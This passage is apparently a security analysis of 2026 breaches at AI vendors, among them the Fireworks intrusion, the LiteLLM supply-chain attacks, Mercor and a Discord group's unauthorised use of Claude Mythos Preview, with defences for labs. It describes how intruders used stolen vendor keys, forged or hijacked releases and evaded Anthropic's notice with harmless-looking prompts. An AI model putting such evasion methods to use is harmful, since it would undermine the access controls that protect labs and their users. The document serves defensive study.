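The intruder took the names, addresses and driver's licence numbers of about 150,000 Uber drivers (Arghire, 2026, *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People*). *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gives the count as over 149,000. The first state filings to become public had listed only about 7,870 people in three states.

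In its notice, Uber attributed the breach to compromised credentials at a service provider. It didn't name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber had built a separate cloud environment for the vendor, and the intruder read the data there with the vendor's valid credentials. Uber's alerts never fired, David reports, presumably because Uber had authorised those credentials to access the data.

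Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials on 6 October. The intruder read Uber's data the next day, but Uber didn't hear about the misuse until 9 October, when it immediately cut its connections to Fireworks. If Fireworks had warned Uber on 6 October and Uber had reacted as quickly, the theft might not have happened. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers were at risk. But a vendor that waits to find out will warn some of them too late, and a false alarm would have left Uber without the service for only a few days.

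Uber's investigation confirmed on 13 October that the intruder had reached personal data, and the company says it has found no misuse so far.

### Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. AI labs can learn the most from its case because it shared training material with Fireworks. It had issued Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of agent traces, which are records of what its coding agents did in users' sessions. The traces were mostly from 2025, and all came from users whose settings let Cursor train models on their data.

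According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks had exposed the key, and an intruder obtained it and copied data from the bucket. The traces contained a small number of credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used these to get into several online tools that Cursor's staff relied on, and from there took archived source code, support emails, usage figures and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

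On 29 October the intruder used another stolen credential to put tampered copies of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. At most 5,000 users may have received one. The marketplace draws its extensions from Open VSX, which never held the tampered version, so automatically comparing the cache with Open VSX would have exposed the swap.

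Only a small part of the leaked data started the breach. The bucket exposed traces from fewer than 0.05 per cent of users and API credentials from less than 0.01 per cent of customers. Cursor's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, and the company cancelled the vendor's key and began replacing credentials. Cursor gives no date for either step, so it isn't clear how long the key kept working after Fireworks' first bulletin. The last attempt Cursor saw was on 1 November, and its defences blocked it.

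Cursor also has close ties to a frontier developer. In its notice, Cursor counts Grok Bot and other SpaceX AI products among its own and says the incident did not affect them. It also says the intruder did not reach the system it uses to ship its software or the keys it uses to sign releases. If the leaked credentials had given access to those instead, every Cursor user could have been exposed.

### Notion

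Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify chats for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a day-by-day account. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion had disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks.

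Two days later Fireworks said that customer data might be involved after all. On 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which contained transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI from under 1 per cent of workspaces. Most transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, but this gave limited protection because people put names and company business into chats. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted in.

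Notion's decision to delete the data on 4 November was sensible, although it could not affect copies that intruders already had. Notion acted before anyone had told it that real customer data was at stake, and the first report it received turned out to have understated the problem. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October also understated the problem, naming one tampered version of the extension, while the fuller account two weeks later named two.

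Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their losses to the same vendor, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. Uber's dates fit the first break-in. Notion's late notification could fit either break-in, and Cursor doesn't say when the intruder copied its data.

### The market for stolen model access

Fireworks attributes the attack to a well-known criminal group that resells access to language models. In this scheme, which security researchers call LLMjacking, a thief steals a working API key or account, sells access to it at a discount, and leaves the owner to pay the bill. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks linked the group only to the early October incident and did not say who was responsible for the later one.

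Some groups now specialise in breaking into AI systems and pass the access to others who sell it. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victim shut off access, according to Greig. Unit 42 says a stolen credential turns a quick profit because AI processing is scarce and expensive and many accounts scale up without limit by default. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes decoy servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, more than 500 a day.

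Such a group has little use for the weights of an open model, which anyone can download. It wants someone else's chips to run them on, so the model files at Fireworks may have been a by-product of a search for keys. Labs still have reason to worry, because ordinary criminals have a steady incentive to break into the companies that host models, whatever those companies store. A gang that found a closed lab's weights while looking for keys would presumably find a buyer.

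OffSeq's *LLMjacking*, a summary of advice from the security company Kaspersky, recommends usage quotas and monitoring of how much processing an account consumes. These measures defend against resale by limiting the bill, but they would not have protected Uber's records or anyone's model, because copying stored files uses almost no AI processing.

### Vendor keys that expire or work in only one place

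A long-lived key works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. Instead, the customer's system can issue a new key each time the vendor's job starts and proves its identity, and let that key expire after, say, an hour. An intruder who then reads a list of stored keys will find that most have expired.

This would probably have helped in the first Fireworks intrusion, where the known method was reading stored secrets. It would have helped less on 24 October, because an intruder who can run a workload inside the vendor's systems may be able to request a new key just as a legitimate job does.

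Network restrictions have the same strength and gap. The customer's storage can refuse any request that doesn't come from the vendor's own addresses, which makes a stolen key useless elsewhere, but an intruder inside the vendor's network can still use it. Cursor adopted this measure after the breach "where possible". The qualification is understandable, because a vendor that rents machines from several clouds may have a long and changing list of addresses. The two measures work best together, since the intruder then has to carry out the whole theft from inside the vendor's network, where the vendor has some chance of noticing.

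Other companies had stored secrets exposed in the following weeks, with no stated link to Fireworks. On 1 November, Allam reported in *Security Disclosure* (2026) that an attacker had accessed the environment variables of some customers of Trigger.dev, a service that runs background jobs. Later that month, the web host Acquia found that intruders might have copied its customers' environment variables. In *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), Acquia tells every customer to delete and reissue the credentials stored in those variables. Customers would avoid most of that work if their keys expired within an hour.

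Narrow permissions alone were not enough to protect Cursor. Its key was read-only and opened a single bucket, close to what a security reviewer would ask for, but the bucket contained other keys. A credential in effect gives access to everything that the data behind it can unlock. A lab that shares agent traces with a vendor should scan them for secrets first and remove them once the vendor has finished. Coding traces need particular care because agents handle passwords and keys in their ordinary work.

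### Storage and encryption at the host

Dividing storage by customer can limit how far a breach spreads, but it can't protect the data in an environment that an intruder has entered. The intruder got everything Uber had put in its separate environment, though there is no sign that the breach spread to the rest of Uber's systems.

Inside Fireworks, internal credentials gave access to several customers' accounts. A provider can give each customer a separate storage area with a separate encryption key and still lose all of them if one staff login or automated service can open every area. The provider therefore has to divide its own access by customer too. That is difficult for a firm with about 300 employees and 10,000 customers, most of whom share its machines. A frontier lab could afford the dedicated machines that RAND expects, with separate administrators.

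Customer-held encryption keys protect weights only while the vendor isn't using the weights. If a customer trains a model over three days and leaves the checkpoints in the vendor's storage for the remaining 87 days of a quarter, an intruder could read the checkpoints on 3 of the 90 days with customer-held keys, instead of on all 90. Deleting the checkpoints from the vendor's storage after training would be a simpler way to get the same protection. For a model that is still in training or that answers requests around the clock, customer-held keys protect only spare copies and backups. The "incomplete models" may have been models still in training.

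The customer also has to decide who can get the key from its key service. If the service releases the key to anyone with the vendor's internal credentials, an intruder who steals those credentials can get it too. The proposed solution is confidential computing with hardware attestation. Until a host offers this, the customer has to rely on controls that don't depend on keeping the weights unreadable, such as network restrictions, divided access, alerts and checks on suppliers.

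### Alerts on valid credentials

Alerts for failed logins or unknown accounts will miss an intruder with a valid key. Detecting one requires alerts for unusual behaviour, such as a vendor's key being used from a new network, to open files it has never been used to open, or to download in an hour what it is normally used to read in a month. Uber's alerts missed the intruder, while Cursor's monitoring caught one at some stage of a longer break-in.

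An alert can stop more of a theft when the files are large, because they take longer to copy. At a generous kilobyte each, 150,000 records of names, addresses and licence numbers total 150 MB, which takes little more than a second to copy over a one-gigabit connection. No security team can respond that fast, so Uber's alerts could at best have shortened the two days it took the company to learn of the theft. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours to copy over the same connection. An alert in the first few minutes would leave time to stop most of that transfer if it automatically cancelled the key or promptly reached someone with the authority to cancel it. Adapters and small models fall between these sizes, and many would take less than a minute to copy.

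### The vendor's own suppliers

None of the controls on Fireworks' own credentials would have stopped the second intrusion at its source, because it began at another company, a cloud provider. Fireworks' customers would normally have had no contract with that provider and no say in its security, and they might not have thought to ask about it. A customer that asks which suppliers handle its data will be told about the ones that are supposed to, and that list could easily omit a company that hosts research machines.

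It would be more useful to ask the vendor which of its machines can reach customer data, and who else controls those machines. An intruder on Fireworks' development machines caused further loss of customer data. If those machines had held no customer files and no credentials for the systems that did, the breach at the cloud provider would have affected mainly Fireworks itself.

RAND's SL3 rule requires such suppliers to match the lab's own security. Taken literally, it would cover the cloud provider as well as Fireworks, and perhaps the cloud provider's suppliers too. A lab can't inspect all of them, but it can require its host to design each system on the assumption that the company whose infrastructure it runs on will be breached at some point, and then test whether the host has done so.

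Fireworks has made some progress in that direction since October. According to 杨, it has removed excess privileges, replaced the affected credentials, restricted the network paths between its systems and moved its Fireworks Lab training jobs into an isolated environment. It has also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets for batch jobs and some kinds of training. Cursor and Notion have already moved their inference traffic to new hosts, and each now has to ask its new host the same questions.

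## From a poisoned software package to unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

The intruders at Fireworks began with stolen credentials. Thieves can collect credentials in bulk by adding malicious code to a software package that thousands of companies install, because the code then runs inside each of them. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP did this to LiteLLM, a package popular with AI developers. One victim was Mercor, which supplies several AI labs. By April a handful of people had reportedly used knowledge stolen from Mercor to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The evidence is strong for the first steps in this chain and weaker for the later ones.

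### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models in a single format. Companies can also run it as a gateway, a server that connects their staff and software to outside models. The gateway stores the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database. Anyone who breaks into that server gets all of these keys, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for AI developers.

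The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built its software, and the altered scanner gave TeamPCP a token for publishing on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

On 24 March TeamPCP used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). VentureBeat (2026) reports that customers had downloaded them nearly 47,000 times by then. The added code searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. TeamPCP bypassed LiteLLM's build system and did not change its source code.

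The link between Trivy and the LiteLLM compromise is well established. PyPI's security team traced the upload to a token stolen through Trivy, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. LiteLLM said in March only that it believed the problem came from Trivy.

In August, the security firm CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 build pipelines (the automated systems that turn source code into finished software), according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. Its list included Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. A second firm, Hudson Rock, examined a 195 TB file of stolen material and released a 153 GB archive from it. CloudSEK's pipeline count is about nine times the number of downloads, so it probably includes pipelines that never installed LiteLLM but whose credentials were on a machine that did.

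Nearly five months after the theft, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked, even though the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

### What Mercor held

Mercor recruits people to write and grade training material for AI models. VentureBeat values it at $10 billion and lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers. It held personal information about its recruits, as well as material from the labs, including references to Meta's training methods.

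According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a group using the name Lapsus$ singled out Mercor and got in through the LiteLLM compromise. It allegedly took about 4 TB of data. Meta froze its work with Mercor, and a class action followed within five days. A group using the same name reached Okta through a vendor in 2022.

There is little doubt that the breach happened, and both VentureBeat and Tom's Hardware trace it to LiteLLM. It is less clear how Lapsus$ benefited from TeamPCP's work. Lapsus$ may have bought the stolen credentials, or the two groups may have cooperated. The 4 TB figure is only an allegation.

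The malicious package was built to steal credentials, so someone presumably used Mercor's stolen credentials to log in and copy the files. Copying 4 TB takes about nine hours over a one-gigabit connection, so a prompt alert could have stopped most of the theft. Mercor could also have avoided the compromise by not installing a version of LiteLLM that was less than an hour old.

The labs could do less to protect the material they sent Mercor, because its workers needed to read it to do their jobs. Encrypting it with keys that Mercor never received would have made it useless to them. A lab can still limit what a data vendor keeps after each project. It can also remove unneeded explanations from the instructions it sends, and the Mythos incident suggests that internal names are worth removing too.

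### The unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

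Bloomberg first reported the unauthorised access, and most of what follows comes from its account. A few people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had access to some of the company's systems. The group guessed the model's location using Anthropic's earlier naming habits, which it knew about from the Mercor breach.

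The group used Mythos continuously and still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April. Nobody has published the date the access ended. Tom's Hardware reports that the group's members avoided questions about cybersecurity and asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. The statement did not confirm the details of the group's story.

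Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes people using a model that stayed on its servers, although the headline uses the word "leaked". None of these reports describes a theft of weights, so Anthropic could end the access by cancelling accounts. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a state agency with the same access would still not have had the weights.

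The role of the Mercor data is the least certain part of the chain. The evidence for it comes from one news organisation's account of how a small group made a guess, and the group might have guessed correctly without Mercor. The group probably needed the contractor's access, but the leaked names may only have saved time.

A hidden address is weak protection because outsiders can learn the naming conventions from documents, code and former staff. The server should check on every request whether the account is allowed to use that model. It would then have refused the contractor's account even with the right address, unless someone had given the account permission for Mythos by mistake.

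An alert whenever a vendor with no work to do on Mythos used it would have given Anthropic a better chance of detecting the unauthorised use, and could have gone off on the first day. Monitoring prompts would have been less useful here, since a request for a website looks harmless.

### How build provenance works

The malicious LiteLLM packages of March never passed through LiteLLM's own build system. Build provenance exists largely to expose packages of this kind. The process has six steps:

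1. A developer saves a change to the source repository, which gives that version of the code a unique identifier.
2. A build service starts a clean machine, fetches that version and follows a stored set of instructions, called a workflow, to produce the package.
3. The service calculates the package's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
4. The service writes a statement linking the fingerprint to the repository, the version of the code and the workflow, and signs it.
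5. The workflow uploads the package and the signed statement to a public registry.
6. Before installation, the customer's software recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expects.

An industry framework called SLSA grades how well a build service does this. At Build Level 3, the service prevents builds from influencing one another and ensures that the build instructions the project's developers write can't access the signing key.

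Someone with a stolen publishing token can upload a package, but can't make the official build service sign a provenance statement for it. A customer who required valid provenance would have rejected the March versions if LiteLLM had been issuing it for its normal releases.

The signed statement covers only what the build service did, not whether the person who started the build was authorised to do so. An intruder who takes control of the workflow can therefore get a genuine signature for a malicious package, with a statement that is correct in every detail, and intruders did almost exactly this in two later attacks.

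### The May attack and OpenAI

TanStack is a family of website-building packages that developers download from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. On 11 May 2026 a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) took over TanStack's release system and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Within hours it had spread to more than 160 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. The security firm Wiz attributed the attack to TeamPCP with high confidence.

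All 84 versions had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, according to VentureBeat. They came from the right repository and workflow, and the build service had issued a real identity for the job. Nobody had stolen a maintainer's password. A customer who checked the provenance correctly would have accepted all of them.

Two days later OpenAI confirmed that the attack had compromised two employees' devices and the intruders had taken credentials from its internal code repositories. OpenAI began revoking the certificates that identify its Mac programs as genuine, and required all users of its desktop software to update by 12 June. This was a sensible precaution because a thief with a working certificate could make a fake OpenAI program that a Mac would trust. VentureBeat says the attack did not target OpenAI's models.

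After an earlier attack through another package, Axios, OpenAI had begun giving its devices new settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices had not received them yet. This is a normal problem in a large company. A lab that has updated 99 per cent of its 5,000 devices still has 50 exposed.

Snyk, a software security company, recommends that projects allow publishing from only one workflow and one branch (a separate line of development) instead of from the whole repository. This gives an intruder fewer places to start a release from, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the approved workflow.

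### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, closing the route that TeamPCP had used. It moved releases to a separate repository and adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts packages from a named workflow without a permanent token. It also began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

Another route opened on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. An intruder used the key on 10 October, 136 days later.

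The agent system stored a login token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. Two-factor login did not help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check. The intruder soon used the owner's powers to obtain two engineers' tokens.

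LiteLLM normally required one engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve it. A few days earlier, it had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The intruder met the two-person requirement alone by starting the release with one stolen token and approving it with another.

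The relaxed rule may not have mattered much. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the restriction anyway. To still work after an owner's account is stolen, an approval step has to be enforced somewhere that account can't change it, such as at the registry or on a separate system that controls publication.

On 21 October the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as LiteLLM later put it. The intruder had made the pipeline take its code from a malicious repository outside LiteLLM's control. A careful provenance check would have caught this only if the provenance statement named that repository, and not just the one running the build. Many customers don't check provenance at all.

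An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, 27 minutes after publication began, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20. It was early morning in California, and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove the images.

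Customers downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to a count by Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the package's publication, the intruder was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon credentials. This fits the trade in stolen model access that Fireworks blamed for its own breach. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October package.

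The intruder's identity is unknown. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but LiteLLM has not attributed the second attack to that group.

Since 15 November LiteLLM has used keyless signing for its releases. The build job proves its identity and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. But an intruder who controls the build job can still request a certificate, so keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release.

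### Pinning versions and waiting before updates

Customers can protect themselves without knowing whether a publisher's build system is secure. One way is to pin each package by specifying its exact version and preferably its fingerprint. A new release then has no effect until someone chooses to install it.

Pinning worked in March for customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. It was less reliable in October, when malicious images appeared under labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". A customer who asked for "main-stable" had not pinned anything, because the publisher can move that label to a different image at any time, whereas a fingerprint always refers to the same image.

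The pins also have to cover packages that other packages bring in. LiteLLM warned in March that some victims might have unknowingly installed its package as part of a tool for building AI agents. A project with fewer dependencies has fewer pins to maintain. LiteLLM was unaffected by the malicious Mistral package in May because it had never used the package and called Mistral's service directly.

Tools used during the build need to be pinned too. Trivy was not part of the software that LiteLLM shipped to customers, so a list of the product's components could easily have left it out, but it ran on a machine that had a publishing token.

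Customers who pin versions still have to decide when a new version is safe to adopt. Waiting before they upgrade helps, because researchers spotted all three malicious releases quickly.

| Release | How the attackers published it | Would a provenance check have rejected it? | Discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | With a stolen token, outside the build system | Yes, if normal releases had provenance | Removed from use after about 40 minutes |
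| TanStack, May | Through the official build system | No | Detected within 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October | Through the official build system | Only if the statement named the malicious source | Reported after 27 minutes; quarantined on PyPI after 1 hour 44 minutes |

Waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected customers from the malicious LiteLLM packages, and very probably from TanStack's. A seven-day wait could have protected LiteLLM itself in March. If the Trivy scanner was compromised on 19 March, LiteLLM would still have been using an older version of it on 24 March, when TeamPCP published the malicious packages.

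Security firms examine new releases as they appear, so they can find many malicious packages even if every customer waits to install them. Researchers found the May and October attacks quickly without relying on less careful customers to install the packages first and get infected. Malicious code that does nothing for a month could still get through.

The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Cl0p was already stealing files when Progress published its fix for MOVEit, and a customer who waited another week to install it would have given the attackers another week to steal its files. A lab therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes that still requires someone to read the change before approving it. LiteLLM now offers fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before it publishes them, which gives customers time to inspect a fix before attackers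 can study it.

A frontier lab can apply these rules most easily through an internal copy of the public registries. The lab adds a package to its copy after the waiting period, and blocks direct connections to the public registries. One setting then covers every machine on the network, including any that have missed their latest update. Laptops outside the office still need their own settings or a connection through the lab's network. This is cheap for a frontier lab, and it would probably have prevented the infections at OpenAI.

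### Limiting what a malicious package can reach

Some malicious packages will get through, but the credentials they steal are less useful if they are short-lived. A master key that expired after 30 days would have stopped working in late June, more than three months before the intruder tried it. The keys that Beaumont tested in August would also have expired. In October the intruder took about four and a half hours to start trying stolen Amazon credentials, and most keys with a one-hour life would have expired by then.

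A fast attacker can use credentials before they expire, as the May worm did when it immediately used its access to TanStack's build system. Credentials therefore also need narrow permissions. LiteLLM's agents could have proposed changes with a token that gave no control over releases, and the intruder would then have needed another way in.

The most important way to protect model weights here is to keep build machines away from them, since building a package doesn't require a copy of the model. A lab can block its build machines from connecting to checkpoint storage, give them no credentials for it, and use separate accounts for the machines that hold weights. A malicious scanner like the altered Trivy could then steal code and publishing tokens, which would be serious, but not the model.

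Employees' devices need the same treatment. The two infected devices at OpenAI gave access to credentials in internal repositories, and the May worm also searched for password vaults and the files where AI coding tools store their keys. If a researcher's laptop can open checkpoint storage, a malicious package on that laptop may be able to open it too. RAND's SL3 is defined against attackers with several months and $1 million, who would have time to wait for a researcher to log in.

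This separation can't cover the software that loads a model and answers requests, because that software has to read the weights. It usually includes many outside packages. Those packages deserve the longest wait and the closest inspection, and the machines that run them should have no general access to the internet. Without that access, the March malware would have had nowhere to send the credentials it collected.

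### Why labs let outsiders in

Anthropic could have avoided the Mythos incident by giving contractors and partners no access. Lindner said that a leak was bound to happen once thousands of people at 40 companies could probably use the model, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He is right that wider access raises the risk, but keeping everyone out would also stop outsiders from testing a model before its release.

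*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the case for giving outsiders access to frontier AI models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts and wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Labs test their own models thoroughly, but they work under commercial pressure and may miss problems. Outsiders can confirm a lab's results, try other methods, add skills the lab lacks, and give governments and the public a reason to trust the findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

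Labs also face some official pressure to grant access. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code doesn't define "sufficient", so each lab and tester has to negotiate what it means. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard, and they argue that the resulting uncertainty leads labs to restrict access more than necessary.

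They use a scale with three levels:

- **AL1** lets testers send questions to the model and read its answers, with basic documentation.
- **AL2** adds partial access to its inner workings, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word. Testers may also fine-tune it and read more about how the lab trained it.
- **AL3** gives full access to the weights, the training data and the internal documents.

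Deeper access allows better tests. A tester with AL1 can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model gave a certain answer, while a tester with AL3 can look for the cause inside the model. But an intruder who steals the AL3 tester's credentials gets the same access. The report rates the risk of model theft as high for anyone who can read the model's internals. It rates the risk as medium for someone who can only ask questions, because the answers can help train an imitation. Overall, it rates the ability to change the weights as the most dangerous kind of access. These ratings are expert judgements, which the report describes as indicative.

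AL3 appears to conflict with RAND's SL3, which bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A lab can satisfy most of what both levels require by having testers examine the weights inside an environment that it controls and from which they can't export files. Hurel and colleagues recommend such environments, along with hardware-protected areas for work on weights.

### Conditions for access

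The RUSI report proposes that testers' access should cover only the task in hand and expire automatically. Testers would log in with hardware security keys, and the lab would record their sessions and watch for unusual activity. Before access begins, the lab would vet the people involved and assess their organisation's security. Contracts would require the tester to report breaches and destroy data at the end, and both sides would look for dormant accounts. The lab is responsible for the technical measures, and responsibility for most of the others is shared.

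Of these conditions, restricting each account to its task would have helped most with Mythos, because it would have stopped the group at once if Anthropic had enforced it on its servers. Automatic expiry would only have shortened the group's access, and a contractor with continuing work would have received a new credential anyway. Vetting might have made no difference, since whoever hired the contractor had presumably made some checks, and people who pass such checks still share access with friends.

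Hurel and colleagues limit their framework to evaluation companies and independent researchers, so it doesn't formally cover a contractor like the one in the Mythos case or a data supplier like Mercor. Labs have no good reason to treat these groups more leniently. A contractor with an account for routine work may get less scrutiny than an outside tester who asks to see a dangerous model, even though either account could be used to gain unauthorised access.

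The proposed duty to report breaches also needs a deadline. The report suggests that testers should tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours, but it sets no time limit for reporting a breach of the tester's own systems. Fireworks took three days to warn Uber, so a same-day limit for suspected breaches would be sensible.

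## Weights and data that leaked from storage links and approved recipients

A model can also leak without an intruder, when someone with a legitimate copy passes it on or a lab publishes a link that gives access to more than the lab meant to share. The best-documented cases are no longer recent. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and Microsoft disclosed in September 2023 that a link had exposed 38 TB of internal data. Leading labs now usually let outsiders use a private model without downloading it, but accidental publication is still common.

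### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the weights of their newest models private. Meta thought this held back research, so it let approved researchers download LLaMA. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence banned commercial use, and Meta would consider applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Successful applicants received a download link.

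On 3 March someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta had been taking requests for only a week, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A download page by the AI researcher Shawn Presser, under the username shawwn, listed the four models at about 235 GB. That is two bytes for each of their roughly 118 billion parameters, so the leak included all the weights.

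The leaker had accidentally included a personal download link in the torrent. In an interview transcript posted under the username shawwn, Presser describes finding that the link still worked, downloading the models from Meta and telling everyone about it. Meta shut off the link within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on another company's storage service. Cancelling the link stopped downloads from Meta, but the model was already available elsewhere.

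Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It also sent takedown requests, including a notice dated 17 days after the leak that named Presser's download page on GitHub (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, most of them copies of that page, but the torrent didn't depend on any of them.

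In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what safeguards it had used. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, and careful vetting can't do much to offset that growth. For illustration, if each recipient has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred.

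In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". The general public still couldn't easily get it, but any malicious person who looked for it could. Meta soon gave up this halfway position and released the next version, Llama 2, on terms that let other companies, including Mistral, build products on it.

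### Mistral's early-access model

Mistral publishes some of its models and sells access to others. VentureBeat reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, the leading public site for sharing models, on about 28 January 2024. A link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. According to The Decoder, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests.

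Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had retrained the old model from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored the weights at lower precision. It still performed well, which supports RAND's advice to plan for the theft of a compressed copy.

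Mensch suggested on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", rather than demanding a takedown. Mistral could be relaxed about an old model because it had better ones on the way. A lab that had kept a model private because it was dangerous could not have responded this way, and a takedown demand would probably have come too late anyway. Users commenting on Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* noted that people had already converted the files to a standard sixteen-bit format several times.

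### What marking a copy can achieve

Mensch didn't say what the watermark was or how Mistral had used it. The watermark may have identified the customer, or only shown that the model was Mistral's. The company had sent the model to a few selected customers, so it might have found the source by asking them. The watermark did not prevent the leak or slow the spread of copies, and nobody outside Mistral can say whether it survived the conversions.

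Reports differ on how Meta could have traced the LLaMA leak. Presser assumed that Meta had a list of the links it had sent and could match the leaked one to a person. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a unique identifier in the model itself to trace leaks, and that the leaker had left it there. That identifier may well have been the link, which Presser found in a script that came with the weights. If so, Meta had not marked the model itself, and the leaker could have removed the identifier by deleting the script.

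A mark in the weights is harder to lose. The lab gives each recipient a slightly different version of the model and records who received which. A version might have tiny changes to some of its weights, or be trained to give an odd answer to a secret question. The mark has to survive compression and further training, since people who share models routinely do both.

Marking each recipient's copy may deter a recipient who knows about the mark and fears the consequences. It is a weaker deterrent to an intruder who steals that copy, because the mark identifies only the recipient. The lab still learns which partner to investigate and can stop sending that partner new models.

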